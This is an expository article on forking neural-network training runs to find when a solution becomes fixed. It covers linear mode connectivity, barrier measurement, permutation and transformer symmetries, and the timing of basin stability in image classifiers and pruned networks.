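# Forking training runs to find when a network's solution becomes fixed

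## Copying a training run partway and continuing it

Forking a training run means saving a partly trained neural network, making two or more copies of it, and training each copy to the end under slightly different conditions. If the finished copies share a property, that property no longer depended on the varied conditions by the time the network was copied. If the copies differ, something later in training still affected the result. Researchers repeat the procedure from many points along a run to find out when an outcome becomes fixed. They have done this mostly with image classifiers and, more recently, with language models.

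### Training, noise and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that recurs throughout this literature, has about 274,000 of them. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), works in small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

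$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is a full pass through the training data.

The batches come in random order, and many image tasks also use data augmentation, in which the training program crops or flips each picture at random. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, call this randomness SGD noise. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also count the hardware, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. Training noise, in the wider sense, includes all three sources.

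A seed is a number that determines the random choices a program's generator produces. The initial weights and the data order may have separate seeds or share one, so "we trained with five seeds" is an incomplete description. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) gave each source of randomness its own seed and varied one while holding the others constant. Hardware noise has no seed, and in cuDNN, the low-level software library they tested, one can only switch it off, which makes training about 15% slower.

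A checkpoint is the saved state of a run at some step, complete enough for training to resume from it. Saving the weights alone is often not enough, because Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also computes each step from two running averages for every weight: one of recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$). *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the training state as the weights and both averages, $(w, m, v)$. A fork that restored only the weights would start from a state the original run was never in, and its next step could differ. In the paper's experiments on a language model with 77 million weights, a tiny disturbance to either average changed later updates about as much as a disturbance to the weights did.

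Resuming a run also means continuing through the data from where the parent stopped. With ordinary data-loading software, changing the number of machines changes the order of the batches, so resuming on a different number of machines unintentionally forks the run. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that avoids this by using a single data stream that depends only on the seed and the corpus. Resuming from any checkpoint, on any number of machines, yields the same examples in the same order.

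In the loss landscape, each possible setting of the weights is a point, and the loss at that point is its height. Training descends this landscape. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, adopt a picture from earlier work in which the low ground is a network of intersecting basins. A loss basin is a region of low loss in which a straight line between any two solutions stays low. A curved path of low loss usually exists between networks in different basins, but the straight line between them crosses a ridge. Researchers usually use the height of that ridge, called the barrier, to test whether two copies reached the same basin.

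### One fork, step by step

Take ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the set-up that Frankle and colleagues used, a full run lasts about 63,000 steps with 128 pictures in each batch. To fork it at step 2,000, train one network, the parent, for 2,000 steps and save a checkpoint. Load the checkpoint twice. Train one child for the remaining 61,000 steps with one random data order and one set of random crops and flips, and train the other child for the same number of steps with a different order and different crops and flips. Then compare the two finished networks. In notation lightly adapted from the paper, with $k$ for the step of the fork and $T$ for the last step,

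$$w_T^{1} = \mathcal{A}^{k\to T}(w_k, u_1), \qquad w_T^{2} = \mathcal{A}^{k\to T}(w_k, u_2)$$

where $\mathcal{A}^{k\to T}$ is the whole process of training from step $k$ to step $T$, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are two independent draws of noise. Both children start from the same $w_k$, so whatever separates them at the end comes from the noise after step $k$.

Researchers can compare the children in different ways. Frankle and colleagues used the barrier. Fort and colleagues used the barrier and also measured how often two children give the same test picture different labels and how much their patterns of active units differ.

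A single fork tests only one value of $k$, so the experimenter repeats it for many values and plots the difference between the children against the step of the fork. A fork at the very last step always produces identical children because no training remains. The curve is informative because it shows how much earlier the run can be forked with the children still ending up in agreement.

Children of a late fork have fewer steps in which to drift apart, and they might agree for that reason alone. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training every child for the full $T$ steps regardless of when they made the copy, with the learning-rate schedule restarted from the beginning. For ResNet-20 and for VGG-16, another image classifier, the results were indistinguishable from those of the ordinary design. This rules out the explanation for the barrier in those two networks, but shorter training could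 still affect other properties, which might need longer to diverge.

The varied condition can be something other than data order. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a forked-run experiment as two or more continuations from the same checkpoint that differ in a single factor, such as SGD noise, data order or seed, followed by a comparison of the resulting models. The survey includes under this design a study in which degraded training data caused permanent deficits early in training, while the same degradation later did not. Only one factor should differ because if a continuation had both a new data order and a higher learning rate, nobody could tell which change had made its result different.

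Even when only one factor varies, a difference between the finished children may have arisen at step $k$ or long after it, because fresh noise enters at every step after the fork. Kwok and colleagues resolved this by disturbing one copy once, at the fork, and then training both copies with identical noise. The outcome then depends only on the starting weights, so any difference at the end must have grown from that disturbance. This setup is somewhat less realistic, since ordinary training is noisy throughout.

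### What runs from scratch leave out

The more familiar way to study chance in training is to repeat the whole run several times. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 a hundred times for each source of randomness. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, but two networks from the same hundred typically disagreed on more than a tenth of the test images. For language models, *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the existing Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It finds that training is largely stable across these runs, with some exceptions.

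Comparing runs trained from scratch shows how much outcomes vary, but not when they diverge. Suppose that six of ten such runs produce networks that show some behaviour and four do not. The initial weights could have decided this, or the first few hundred batches, or a chance event near the end, and the split would be the same in each case. Forking one of the six runs can narrow down the timing. If copies continued from step 1,000 still split roughly six to four, and copies continued from step 5,000 all show the behaviour, then the outcome of that run became settled between those two steps.

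Runs from scratch are still needed as a baseline, because agreement among child runs is evidence about timing only when separate runs disagree. If all ten networks had shown the behaviour, the data and architecture might have guaranteed it before the first step, and agreement among the child runs would not show when it became fixed.

The two designs differ in what the runs share. Two runs with the same initial weights but different data orders are a fork at step zero, and Frankle and colleagues treat them that way. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly to include training across many seeds, with the PolyPythias runs as their example. Those runs have no trained parent in common, so they belong with the experiments that measure spread.

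### Fixed in what respect, and against what

A claim that the outcome is fixed by step $k$ should specify the property being measured, the kind of noise and the tolerance, because changing any of these can change $k$ substantially.

When a solution appears fixed depends on which property is measured. Summers and Dinneen also effectively ran a forking experiment, though they did not call it that. They trained networks identically for some number of epochs, then let one source of noise vary. The spread in final accuracy was nearly as large when the noise began after 50 of 500 epochs as when it began at the start, and it shrank only gradually as the noise began later. Comparable classifiers settle into their basin well before a tenth of training has passed. The comparison is rough because the networks and schedules differ, but the results are compatible because two networks can share a basin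 and still misclassify different images.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) argues that much of the spread in accuracy between runs comes from the finite size of the test set. Runs score differently on those particular images but would perform almost equally well on an endless supply of new ones. A run's score on one test set may therefore remain undetermined until late in training even when its underlying accuracy was nearly settled from the start. The large language model BERT is an exception, with real differences between runs.

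Average scores can also hide differences between copies. Liu and colleagues changed the weights of their language model at step 2,000 by about one part in 100,000 and continued training the changed and unchanged copies on the same data. Both copies scored exactly 56.0% on 200 questions from PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, but they gave different answers to 28 of them, so each copy must have been right on 14 questions that the other got wrong. The model's answers were therefore not yet fixed at step 2,000, although the model would have seemed fixed from its score alone. The same change at step 4,000 altered no answers.

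Kwok and colleagues found that networks that withstand ordinary training noise still diverge under a large enough disturbance, so a solution is "fixed" only against disturbances of a certain kind and size. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a new batch order shifted the loss on held-out text by about 0.5, while a one-off disturbance to the training state shifted it by less than 0.06. For comparison, the run's loss fell from about 5.5 to 3.9 overall.

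The children's disagreement usually fades gradually during training, so the date when the solution counts as fixed depends on the tolerance. Frankle and colleagues counted a checkpoint as stable to training noise if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line between its children. This margin allows for measurement noise and matches earlier practice. A stricter margin would have given later dates.

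It is useful to know when three properties of a network become fixed: its loss basin, its out-of-distribution behaviour and, if it is an agent (a system that acts over many steps), its goal. Forking experiments have studied the loss basin most, but it is a property of the weights, and people who rely on a network care more about what it does. Out-of-distribution behaviour is what the network does on inputs of a kind that its training data did not contain, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to label pencil sketches. A goal, in the behavioural sense, is the outcome that an agent reliably pursues across situations, which an observer infers from its choices and not from the reward used in training. Knowing when the basin becomes fixed does not by itself establish when the other two do.

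All three concern path dependence, the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to the details and order of its training. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, want to know when a solution becomes fixed because this affects whether they can learn anything about the finished model by inspecting it halfway through training, and whether an intervention at that point will last. Barez and colleagues warn that where capabilities appear abruptly, behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final one.

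A property can also be present without being fixed. Barez and colleagues recount experiments in which small networks resembling language models, trained on artificial sequences, acquired the ability to learn from examples in their input, then lost it and relied on memorisation while the training loss was still falling. A test midway through such a run would have found an ability that the finished network lacked. An outcome can also be fixed before the network reaches it. A ResNet-20 at step 2,000 has 61,000 steps of training left, but the basin in which it will finish may already be settled.

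## How linear connectivity tests whether two copies reached the same solution

Two children of a fork finish training with different weights, even when they have settled in the same loss basin. To test whether they share a basin, researchers average each weight of one child with the corresponding weight of the other, in varying proportions, and measure how well each blended network performs. The blends lie on the straight line between the two children in weight space. If all of them perform about as well as the children do, there is no ridge of high loss along that line.

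### The barrier formula

Write $\mathcal{E}(W)$ for the error of a network with weights $W$, the share of examples it labels wrongly. Frankle and colleagues define the barrier between two networks as the highest error on the line between them, minus the mean error of the endpoints:

$$B(W_1, W_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)\big]$$

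When $B$ is about zero, the pair has linear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a solution at which training ends). Measuring $B$ requires one pass through the data for each blend and no further training. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and averaged the result over nine combinations of initial weights and training noise.

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, subtract a slightly different baseline, the average of the endpoints weighted in the same proportions as the blend, $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If one network has 8% error, the other has 12%, and the error climbs evenly between them, the first formula gives a barrier of 2 percentage points although there is no ridge, and the second gives zero. The choice matters little for children of one fork, because they usually score alike.

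Researchers also compute the barrier using loss instead of error, and the two barriers can disagree. Halving all of a classifier's output scores leaves its predicted labels and error unchanged, but lowers its confidence and changes its loss. The error barrier also has a practical limit. Random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so the error barrier between two ResNet-20s with 8% error each can hardly exceed 82 percentage points, however high the loss gets.

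The barrier can be measured on training or test examples. SGD descends the training loss, so the training barrier describes the landscape the run crossed, while the test barrier shows how well the blends perform on new examples. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues found practically no difference between the two barriers. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the training barrier was slightly higher throughout. As a result, late enough forks of Inception-v3, another image classifier, met the 2-point criterion on test images, but no fork in the range they examined met it on training images.

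### A network with two weights

A network with a single hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and the result by $b$, so it computes $abx$. The target is $x$ itself and the loss is

$$L(a,b) = (ab-1)^2$$

Any pair of weights with $ab = 1$ solves the task perfectly. The pairs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both satisfy this and compute the same function. Their midpoint is $(0,0)$, a network that outputs zero for every input and has a loss of 1. Along the line between the two pairs, the loss is $16\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$, which is zero at both ends and peaks at the midpoint, so the loss barrier is 1.

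Which of the two solutions does training reach? Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2(1-ab)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2(1-ab)\,a$$

and adding these gives

$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = 2(1-ab)(a+b)$$

Near the origin, $ab$ is almost zero, so the sum $a+b$ grows roughly as $e^{2t}$ while the difference $a-b$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-2t}$. The two weights become nearly equal and then move together, towards $(1,1)$ if the sum is positive and towards $(-1,-1)$ if it is negative. The sum cannot change sign by itself, because its rate of change is proportional to its value.

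A run that starts at $a = 0.02$ and $b = -0.01$, where the sum is 0.01, ends very close to $(1,1)$ if undisturbed. If we fork it at $t = 0$ and subtract 0.01 from each weight of one copy, that copy's sum drops by 0.02 to $-0.01$. It ends near $(-1,-1)$, and the barrier between the two finished copies is 1. If we instead fork the run at $t = 1.5$, the sum has already grown to about 0.20. The same change lowers it to 0.18, and both copies end near $(1,1)$ with practically no barrier between them. The outcome changes when the fork is at about $t = 0.35$, when the sum passes 0.02.

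At $t = 1.5$ the loss is still about 0.98, barely below its starting value, and $ab$ does not reach one half until about $t = 2.65$. Long before the network performs its task well, this nudge can no longer change which solution it reaches. A nudge of $-0.3$ at $t = 1.5$ would still flip the outcome.

### Why the path is straight

The test uses a straight line because curved paths of low error usually connect even networks in different basins. Frankle and colleagues expected such paths between all the networks they studied, in which case a test that allowed curves could not show which pairs share a basin.

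Adding a second hidden unit to the small network shows how such a curve can arise. The network now computes $(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)x$. Set its four weights $(a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2)$ to

$$(\cos\theta,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

and let $\theta$ run from 0 to $\pi$. The output is always $(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta)x = x$, so the loss is zero all the way along a half circle from $(1,1,0,0)$ to $(-1,-1,0,0)$. The second unit supplies the output while the weights of the first pass through zero and change sign. With only one hidden unit there is no such detour, since every path from positive $a$ to negative $a$ crosses $a = 0$, where the loss is 1. Large networks have a great many units and so, presumably, a great many detours. The straight line between the ends of the half circle still runs through the origin and still has a barrier of 1. It also leaves nothing to search for, whereas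 a researcher looking for a curve can keep bending it until the loss stays low.

Because the test is this strict, it can give false alarms, so a barrier by itself does not prove that two networks compute different functions. In the one-unit network, $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function and lie on the same unbroken curve of zero loss, $ab = 1$. Their midpoint is $(5.5, 0.55)$, where $ab$ is about 3.0 and the loss is about 4.1, four times the barrier between the solutions of opposite sign. Gradient flow from small weights would not end at $(10, 0.1)$, however, because it keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant and so finishes with nearly equal weights.

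### Symmetries and permutation alignment

In each of these examples the endpoints differ by a symmetry, a change of the weights that leaves the network's function intact. In the one-unit network, one such change is to multiply $a$ by a nonzero number $c$ and divide $b$ by $c$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the symmetries of common network components. Flipping signs ($c = -1$) also works for units that apply the S-shaped function tanh. ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, allow only positive $c$. Symmetries that can be applied gradually, such as rescaling by a slowly growing $c$, turn one solution into a connected set of solutions, while discrete symmetries, which can't be applied gradually, produce separate copies of it.

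The best-studied discrete symmetry is permutation. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. In the two-unit network, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ differ only in the order of the units, yet their midpoint outputs $x/2$ and has a loss of 0.25. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing makes two runs with different initial weights arrive at the same one.

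Permutation alignment renumbers one network's neurons to match the other's before anyone blends the two. If layer $i$ has weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$ (the constants added to each neuron's input), and the matrix $P_i$ does the renumbering, the new values are

$$W_i' = P_i W_i P_{i-1}^\top, \qquad b_i' = P_i b_i$$

The factor $P_{i-1}^\top$ compensates for the renumbering of the layer below, and the network's inputs and final outputs keep their order. Weight matching looks for the permutations that bring the two sets of weights closest together. Activation matching compares the neurons' outputs on training data instead. Finding the best match by weights is NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known, so researchers use approximations.

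Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG-16 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different initial weights and training noise, then computed one permutation to align the finished networks. It reduced the error barrier between them from around 70 points to between 3 and 8, and the barrier stayed in that range when they applied the same permutation to the two networks' checkpoints from any matching step of training. When they forked both runs late enough for children of the same parent to connect with each other, the permutation computed from the parents also aligned a child of one with a child of the other, without being fitted to the children. One permutation therefore maps a whole basin onto another, which is a good reason to treat the basin, rather than the individual network, as what a run selects. However, a barrier of 3 to 8 points exceeds the usual 2-point margin, and Sharma and colleagues call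 such pairs only "essentially" connected.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that practically all solutions found by SGD would fall into one basin if one accounted for permutations. Sharma and colleagues point out that the evidence supports a weaker claim, that for each pair of sufficiently wide networks, some permutation connects that pair. The stronger claim would require that renumbering each network's neurons just once could connect all the networks with one another. To test this, they trained three networks, aligned the first and second to the third, and measured the barrier between the first and second. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider but stayed well above the one left by aligning the two directly. Even a single pair may need extra width. To connect aligned ResNets with no barrier, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*,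 followed earlier work in making them 32 times as wide as usual.

A failed alignment is weak evidence that two networks reached different solutions, because the search may have missed a permutation that works. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching failed to align checkpoints from before about epoch 80, even though the permutation from the end of training aligned them well.

Forked copies start with their neurons in the same order, so researchers normally compare them without aligning the neurons first. Copies forked very early might still reach the same solution with their neurons in a different order, but in experiments on forked copies, aligning the neurons has not removed the barrier.

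### Symmetries of transformers

Most of this work used image classifiers built from convolutional or fully connected layers. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have more symmetries, so permutation alone is a poorer guide to whether two of them share a solution. Their central component is the attention head, which scores how strongly one token (a word or piece of a word) should draw on another. For tokens with vectors $x_m$ and $x_n$ the score depends on

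$$x_m W_Q W_K^\top x_n^\top$$

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. As with $a$ and $b$ in the small network, we can multiply one matrix by something and undo it in the other, but here the multiplier can be any invertible matrix instead of the number $c$. The same is true of a head's value and output matrices. The heads can also be reordered without changing the layer's output.

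In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for such symmetries, along with rotations of the residual stream, the vector that transformers pass from layer to layer. They trained small transformers from different seeds and compared ways of aligning them. In their "learned matching", an optimizer adjusts the transformation of one network until blends of the two have a low loss. This is a fair test because the optimizer can only choose transformations that leave that network's function unchanged.

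| Alignment method | Loss barrier, vision transformer on CIFAR-10 | Loss barrier, vision transformer on CIFAR-100 | Loss barrier, small GPT-2 on books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, with permutations in place of rotations | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

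Aligning the networks with permutations instead of rotations left a barrier in all three settings. Using permutations alone would have led to the conclusion that the networks lay in separate basins even after alignment, which was wrong for the two vision tasks.

Newer designs change which symmetries exist. Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$ that depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the only remaining symmetries are transformations compatible with every such rotation. For a head of dimension 64, this reduces the allowed transformations of the query and key matrices from 4,096 free parameters to 64. Uniform rescaling of a head is still allowed, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) also notes, and that paper describes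 another rescaling symmetry in the feed-forward layers of Llama-style models. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that all heads in a group must therefore undergo the same transformation.

Tran and colleagues accounted for the symmetries of attention and still found linear connectivity only in some cases. When they re-initialized and retrained just the first attention layer, the networks connected after alignment on every dataset they tried. When they re-initialized the whole model, networks connected on small datasets but not on ImageNet or three large text collections, despite a wide search over head orders and seeds. They suggest that larger data and models make the landscape too complex for linear connectivity, but they don't claim that no connection exists. To their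 knowledge, nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep model across its layers, and there is generally no way to prove that an alignment is the best possible.

Some near-symmetries are not on any such list. Researchers have designed networks whose neurons are not interchangeable, for instance by freezing a different random selection of each neuron's weights. When trained separately, these networks only sometimes connect without alignment. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, trace the failures to the data. The inputs to a layer mostly vary in only a few directions, so a neuron that gets no input from one pixel can often reconstruct it from correlated pixels and compute what its neighbour would have. The neurons therefore remain nearly interchangeable on the inputs that actually occur, and two runs may assign the same features to different neurons.

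*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that, in work so far, linear connectivity typically fails between raw weights but often appears once one accounts for symmetries. A zero barrier is therefore stronger evidence that two copies reached the same solution than a barrier is that they reached different ones. A zero barrier is harder to explain in other ways, whereas a barrier can also come from the same solution in a different arrangement or from a poor alignment.

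### What a zero barrier leaves open

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A zero barrier between two children is necessary for them to lie in the same convex region of low loss, but far from sufficient, because it covers only one of infinitely many lines. For example, low ground shaped like a triangular racetrack has a low straight path between every pair of corners, but the middle is high. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Yunis and others that found low loss throughout the space spanned by several solutions, so real basins may not have a high middle like this, but a test on two children does not establish that.

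Tolerances cause a related difficulty, because two networks can each count as connected to a third but not to each other. In the one-unit network, the barrier between $(1,1)$ and $(2, 0.5)$ is about 0.016, as is the barrier between $(2, 0.5)$ and $(4, 0.25)$, so both pairs count as connected with a tolerance of 0.02. The barrier between $(1,1)$ and $(4, 0.25)$ is 0.32, so that pair does not count as connected. This is a reason to measure several pairs of children directly rather than infer that two are in the same basin from their connections to other networks.

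Connected networks can also differ on individual examples. If two children each mislabel 10 of 100 images, with no overlap, and every blend also mislabels 10, the barrier is zero even though the children disagree on 20 images. The barrier is also an average over one dataset, so a zero barrier on test photographs doesn't show how the blends or the children treat other kinds of input. Whether networks in one basin generalize alike has to be tested separately.

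### Connectivity of the features

A stricter notion looks inside the network. The features of a layer are the outputs of its neurons for a given input. Zhou and colleagues say that two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, in every layer $\ell$, blending the weights gives the same result as blending the features, up to a positive scaling factor:

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) \propto \alpha f^{(\ell)}(W_1) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(W_2)$$

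This condition covers thousands of numbers for each input, while the barrier is one number for a whole dataset. The condition also implies a low barrier. In the output layer, the features are the scores for each class. If both networks give the correct class the highest score, so does any blend of their scores. The blended network can therefore misclassify an input only if at least one of the two networks does. If neither has an error above $\epsilon$, no blend has an error above $2\epsilon$.

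Zhou and colleagues checked the condition on image classifiers, using both children forked after a few epochs and separately trained networks after permutation alignment. For each test image, they compared the direction of the blended network's features with the direction of the blend of the two networks' features. The directions almost matched in nearly all layers whenever the networks were linearly connected, but not when the networks were separately trained and unaligned. The connected networks still differed noticeably in both features and weights, so the match can't be explained by the networks being nearly identical.

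They trace the effect to two conditions, both of which held closely in their measurements. The first is that the ReLU units behave almost linearly between the two networks, which happens when corresponding units are mostly on or off for the same inputs. The second concerns the step from one layer to the next. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the features that enter a layer and $W_1$ and $W_2$ now stand for that layer's weights alone, then blending both gives

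$$\alpha W_1 H_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2 H_2 - \alpha(1-\alpha)(W_1 - W_2)(H_1 - H_2)$$

The first two terms are the desired blend and the last is the damage. The damage is zero when the weight difference maps the feature difference to zero. Weight matching reduces the damage by shrinking the weight difference, and activation matching does so by shrinking the feature difference. In the network $abx$, with solutions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, both differences equal 2 for the input $x = 1$, so the damage at the midpoint is $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 1$, which completely cancels the desired blend.

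## When the loss basin becomes fixed during training

In 2020 Frankle and colleagues measured how early the basin becomes fixed in five image classifiers. The smallest, LeNet, has 266,000 weights and was trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They forked each network at many steps and looked for the earliest fork whose children had a barrier below 2 percentage points.

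When training forked before the first step, the error along the line between the children peaked at the level of random guessing for four of the five networks. For the fifth, LeNet, it rose by less than one percentage point, so LeNet's initial weights already determined its basin. For the other four, the barrier shrank as the fork moved later, until the children connected.

| Network | Dataset | Earliest stable fork | Share of training | Test error at the fork | Final test error |
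|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |

These times come from test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 never met the criterion, so 16% and 20% are the most favourable figures for ImageNet.

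The percentages also depend on how long each run lasts. Inception-v3 needed ten more epochs than ResNet-50 to become stable, but its percentage is lower because its run is nearly twice as long. For ResNet-20, 2,000 steps are about five passes through the 50,000 training images. Fort and colleagues confirmed that result in the same year. They found that the barrier fell close to zero when they forked runs two to five epochs into training, on both CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100.

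### How far the network has come by then

In the two-weight network of the previous section, a small nudge stopped mattering when the loss had barely moved. In the image classifiers, it stopped mattering only after much of the improvement had happened. Starting from the 90% error of random guessing, a ResNet-20 with 25% error has already made about four-fifths of its total improvement. ResNet-50 has made about three-fifths of its improvement by epoch 18. Most of the remaining training steps contribute a fairly small part of the final accuracy, so "3% of training" understates how much the network has already improved.

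At their earliest stable forks, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are still closer in weight space to their initial weights than to their final ones. Two children of such a fork end up separated by more than half the distance that a whole run travels. For Inception-v3 the separation is about half that distance, and for ResNet-50 about a quarter. Every blend on the line between two children does about as well as the children themselves, so the basin must be wide, and training noise can still greatly affect where in it a run ends.

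Frankle and colleagues also compared the children of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with each other at every epoch. Children of a fork at step 2,000 were generally connected throughout. After a fork at step 0, a barrier appeared quickly and kept growing as the networks improved, partly because a barrier can't be large while the endpoints perform little better than chance. So in these networks, the children of a stable fork usually stay in a shared basin throughout training, rather than separating and later returning to one.

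The change doesn't show up in cruder comparisons of the children. The distance between their weights shrinks smoothly as the fork moves later, with no break in the trend where the barrier vanishes. The number of test images that the two children label differently stayed roughly the same regardless of when the fork occurred. Fort and colleagues, who divided this disagreement by the amount expected if the two networks made independent errors, found instead that it fell as the fork moved through the first few epochs, though never to zero. Both studies used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the division doesn't obviously explain their different results.

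### Whether the children merely lacked time

Children of a late fork might be connected only because they had less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues' full-length control ruled this out for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Restarting the learning-rate schedule mattered because ResNet-20's rate drops tenfold at steps 32,000 and 48,000. Without the restart, children forked at step 50,000 would take 13,000 steps at a hundredth of the original rate, and they might stay connected only because their weights could hardly change.

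The objection was never very strong for the earliest stable forks of these two networks, because their children still had at least 97% of the run left. It is stronger for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, whose children had 80% to 84% of the run left, and the control did not cover those networks.

Fort and colleagues instead removed the learning-rate drops, training parents and children at a constant rate over 200 epochs, long enough for the distance between the children to level off. The barrier still disappeared for forks made after two or three epochs.

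In a small replication, *Linear Mode Connectivity in Branching SGD Trajectories*, Shapira separately varied the amount of training before and after the fork. He trained a small digit classifier, a cut-down VGG on CIFAR-10, and the older AlexNet on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For each fork, he measured the loss barrier between the copies after different numbers of separate steps. When the copies had shared little training, the barrier generally grew the longer they trained apart. Past a certain amount of shared training, the barrier stayed low however long they continued, even though their weights and predictions kept diverging. Two copies of the CIFAR-10 network forked at about 50% accuracy were still connected when both had reached about 70%.

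This is direct evidence against lack of time as the explanation, and it comes from networks trained with Adam instead of plain SGD. But the evidence is thin. Shapira repeated the procedure only twice, the final accuracies were low (71% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on TinyImageNet), and the claim that connectivity persists as the networks continue to diverge covers only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Which pruned networks can be retrained

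Frankle and colleagues developed the forking test partly to settle a puzzle about pruning, the removal of weights from a network. Engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but a network that starts out that sparse usually trains badly. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which states that a randomly initialized network contains a sparse subnetwork that can reach full accuracy when trained alone.

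The evidence came from a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning. Researchers train the network to the end, delete the weights with the smallest magnitudes, return the surviving weights to their values at an early step $k$, and train again. They usually repeat this cycle until the network is as sparse as they want. With $k = 0$, the procedure found subnetworks that reached full accuracy in LeNet, but in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 it did so only if the learning rate was lower than usual or rose gradually from a small value (warm-up). With standard settings, the subnetworks fell short of full accuracy by 3.2 points in ResNet-20, 2.8 points in VGG-16 and 2.4 points in each of the ImageNet networks, and nobody had a good explanation for the shortfall.

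Frankle and colleagues forked the subnetworks and found that, at the extreme sparsities they focused on, the subnetworks that reached full accuracy were the ones whose children were linearly connected. They then reset the surviving weights to their values from a slightly later step instead of step 0. The subnetworks that had failed became stable, and at nearly the same $k$ they also reached full or nearly full accuracy.

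| Network | Earliest stable fork, full network | Earliest stable fork, pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | step 500 |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | epoch 6 |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | epoch 5 |

With pruning, three of the four networks became stable earlier in training, and much earlier on ImageNet. Sparsity alone does not have this effect. When the researchers deleted the same share of weights at random, none of the four networks became stable at any step they tried.

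In pruned networks, unlike full ones, the children also agreed more on test images when the barrier between them was low. Pairs of ResNet-20 subnetworks disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images when reset to step 0, and on about 350 when reset to a point where they were stable. Better accuracy explains only part of this drop, because disagreement also fell as a share of the maximum that their error rates allowed, from about half to about a fifth.

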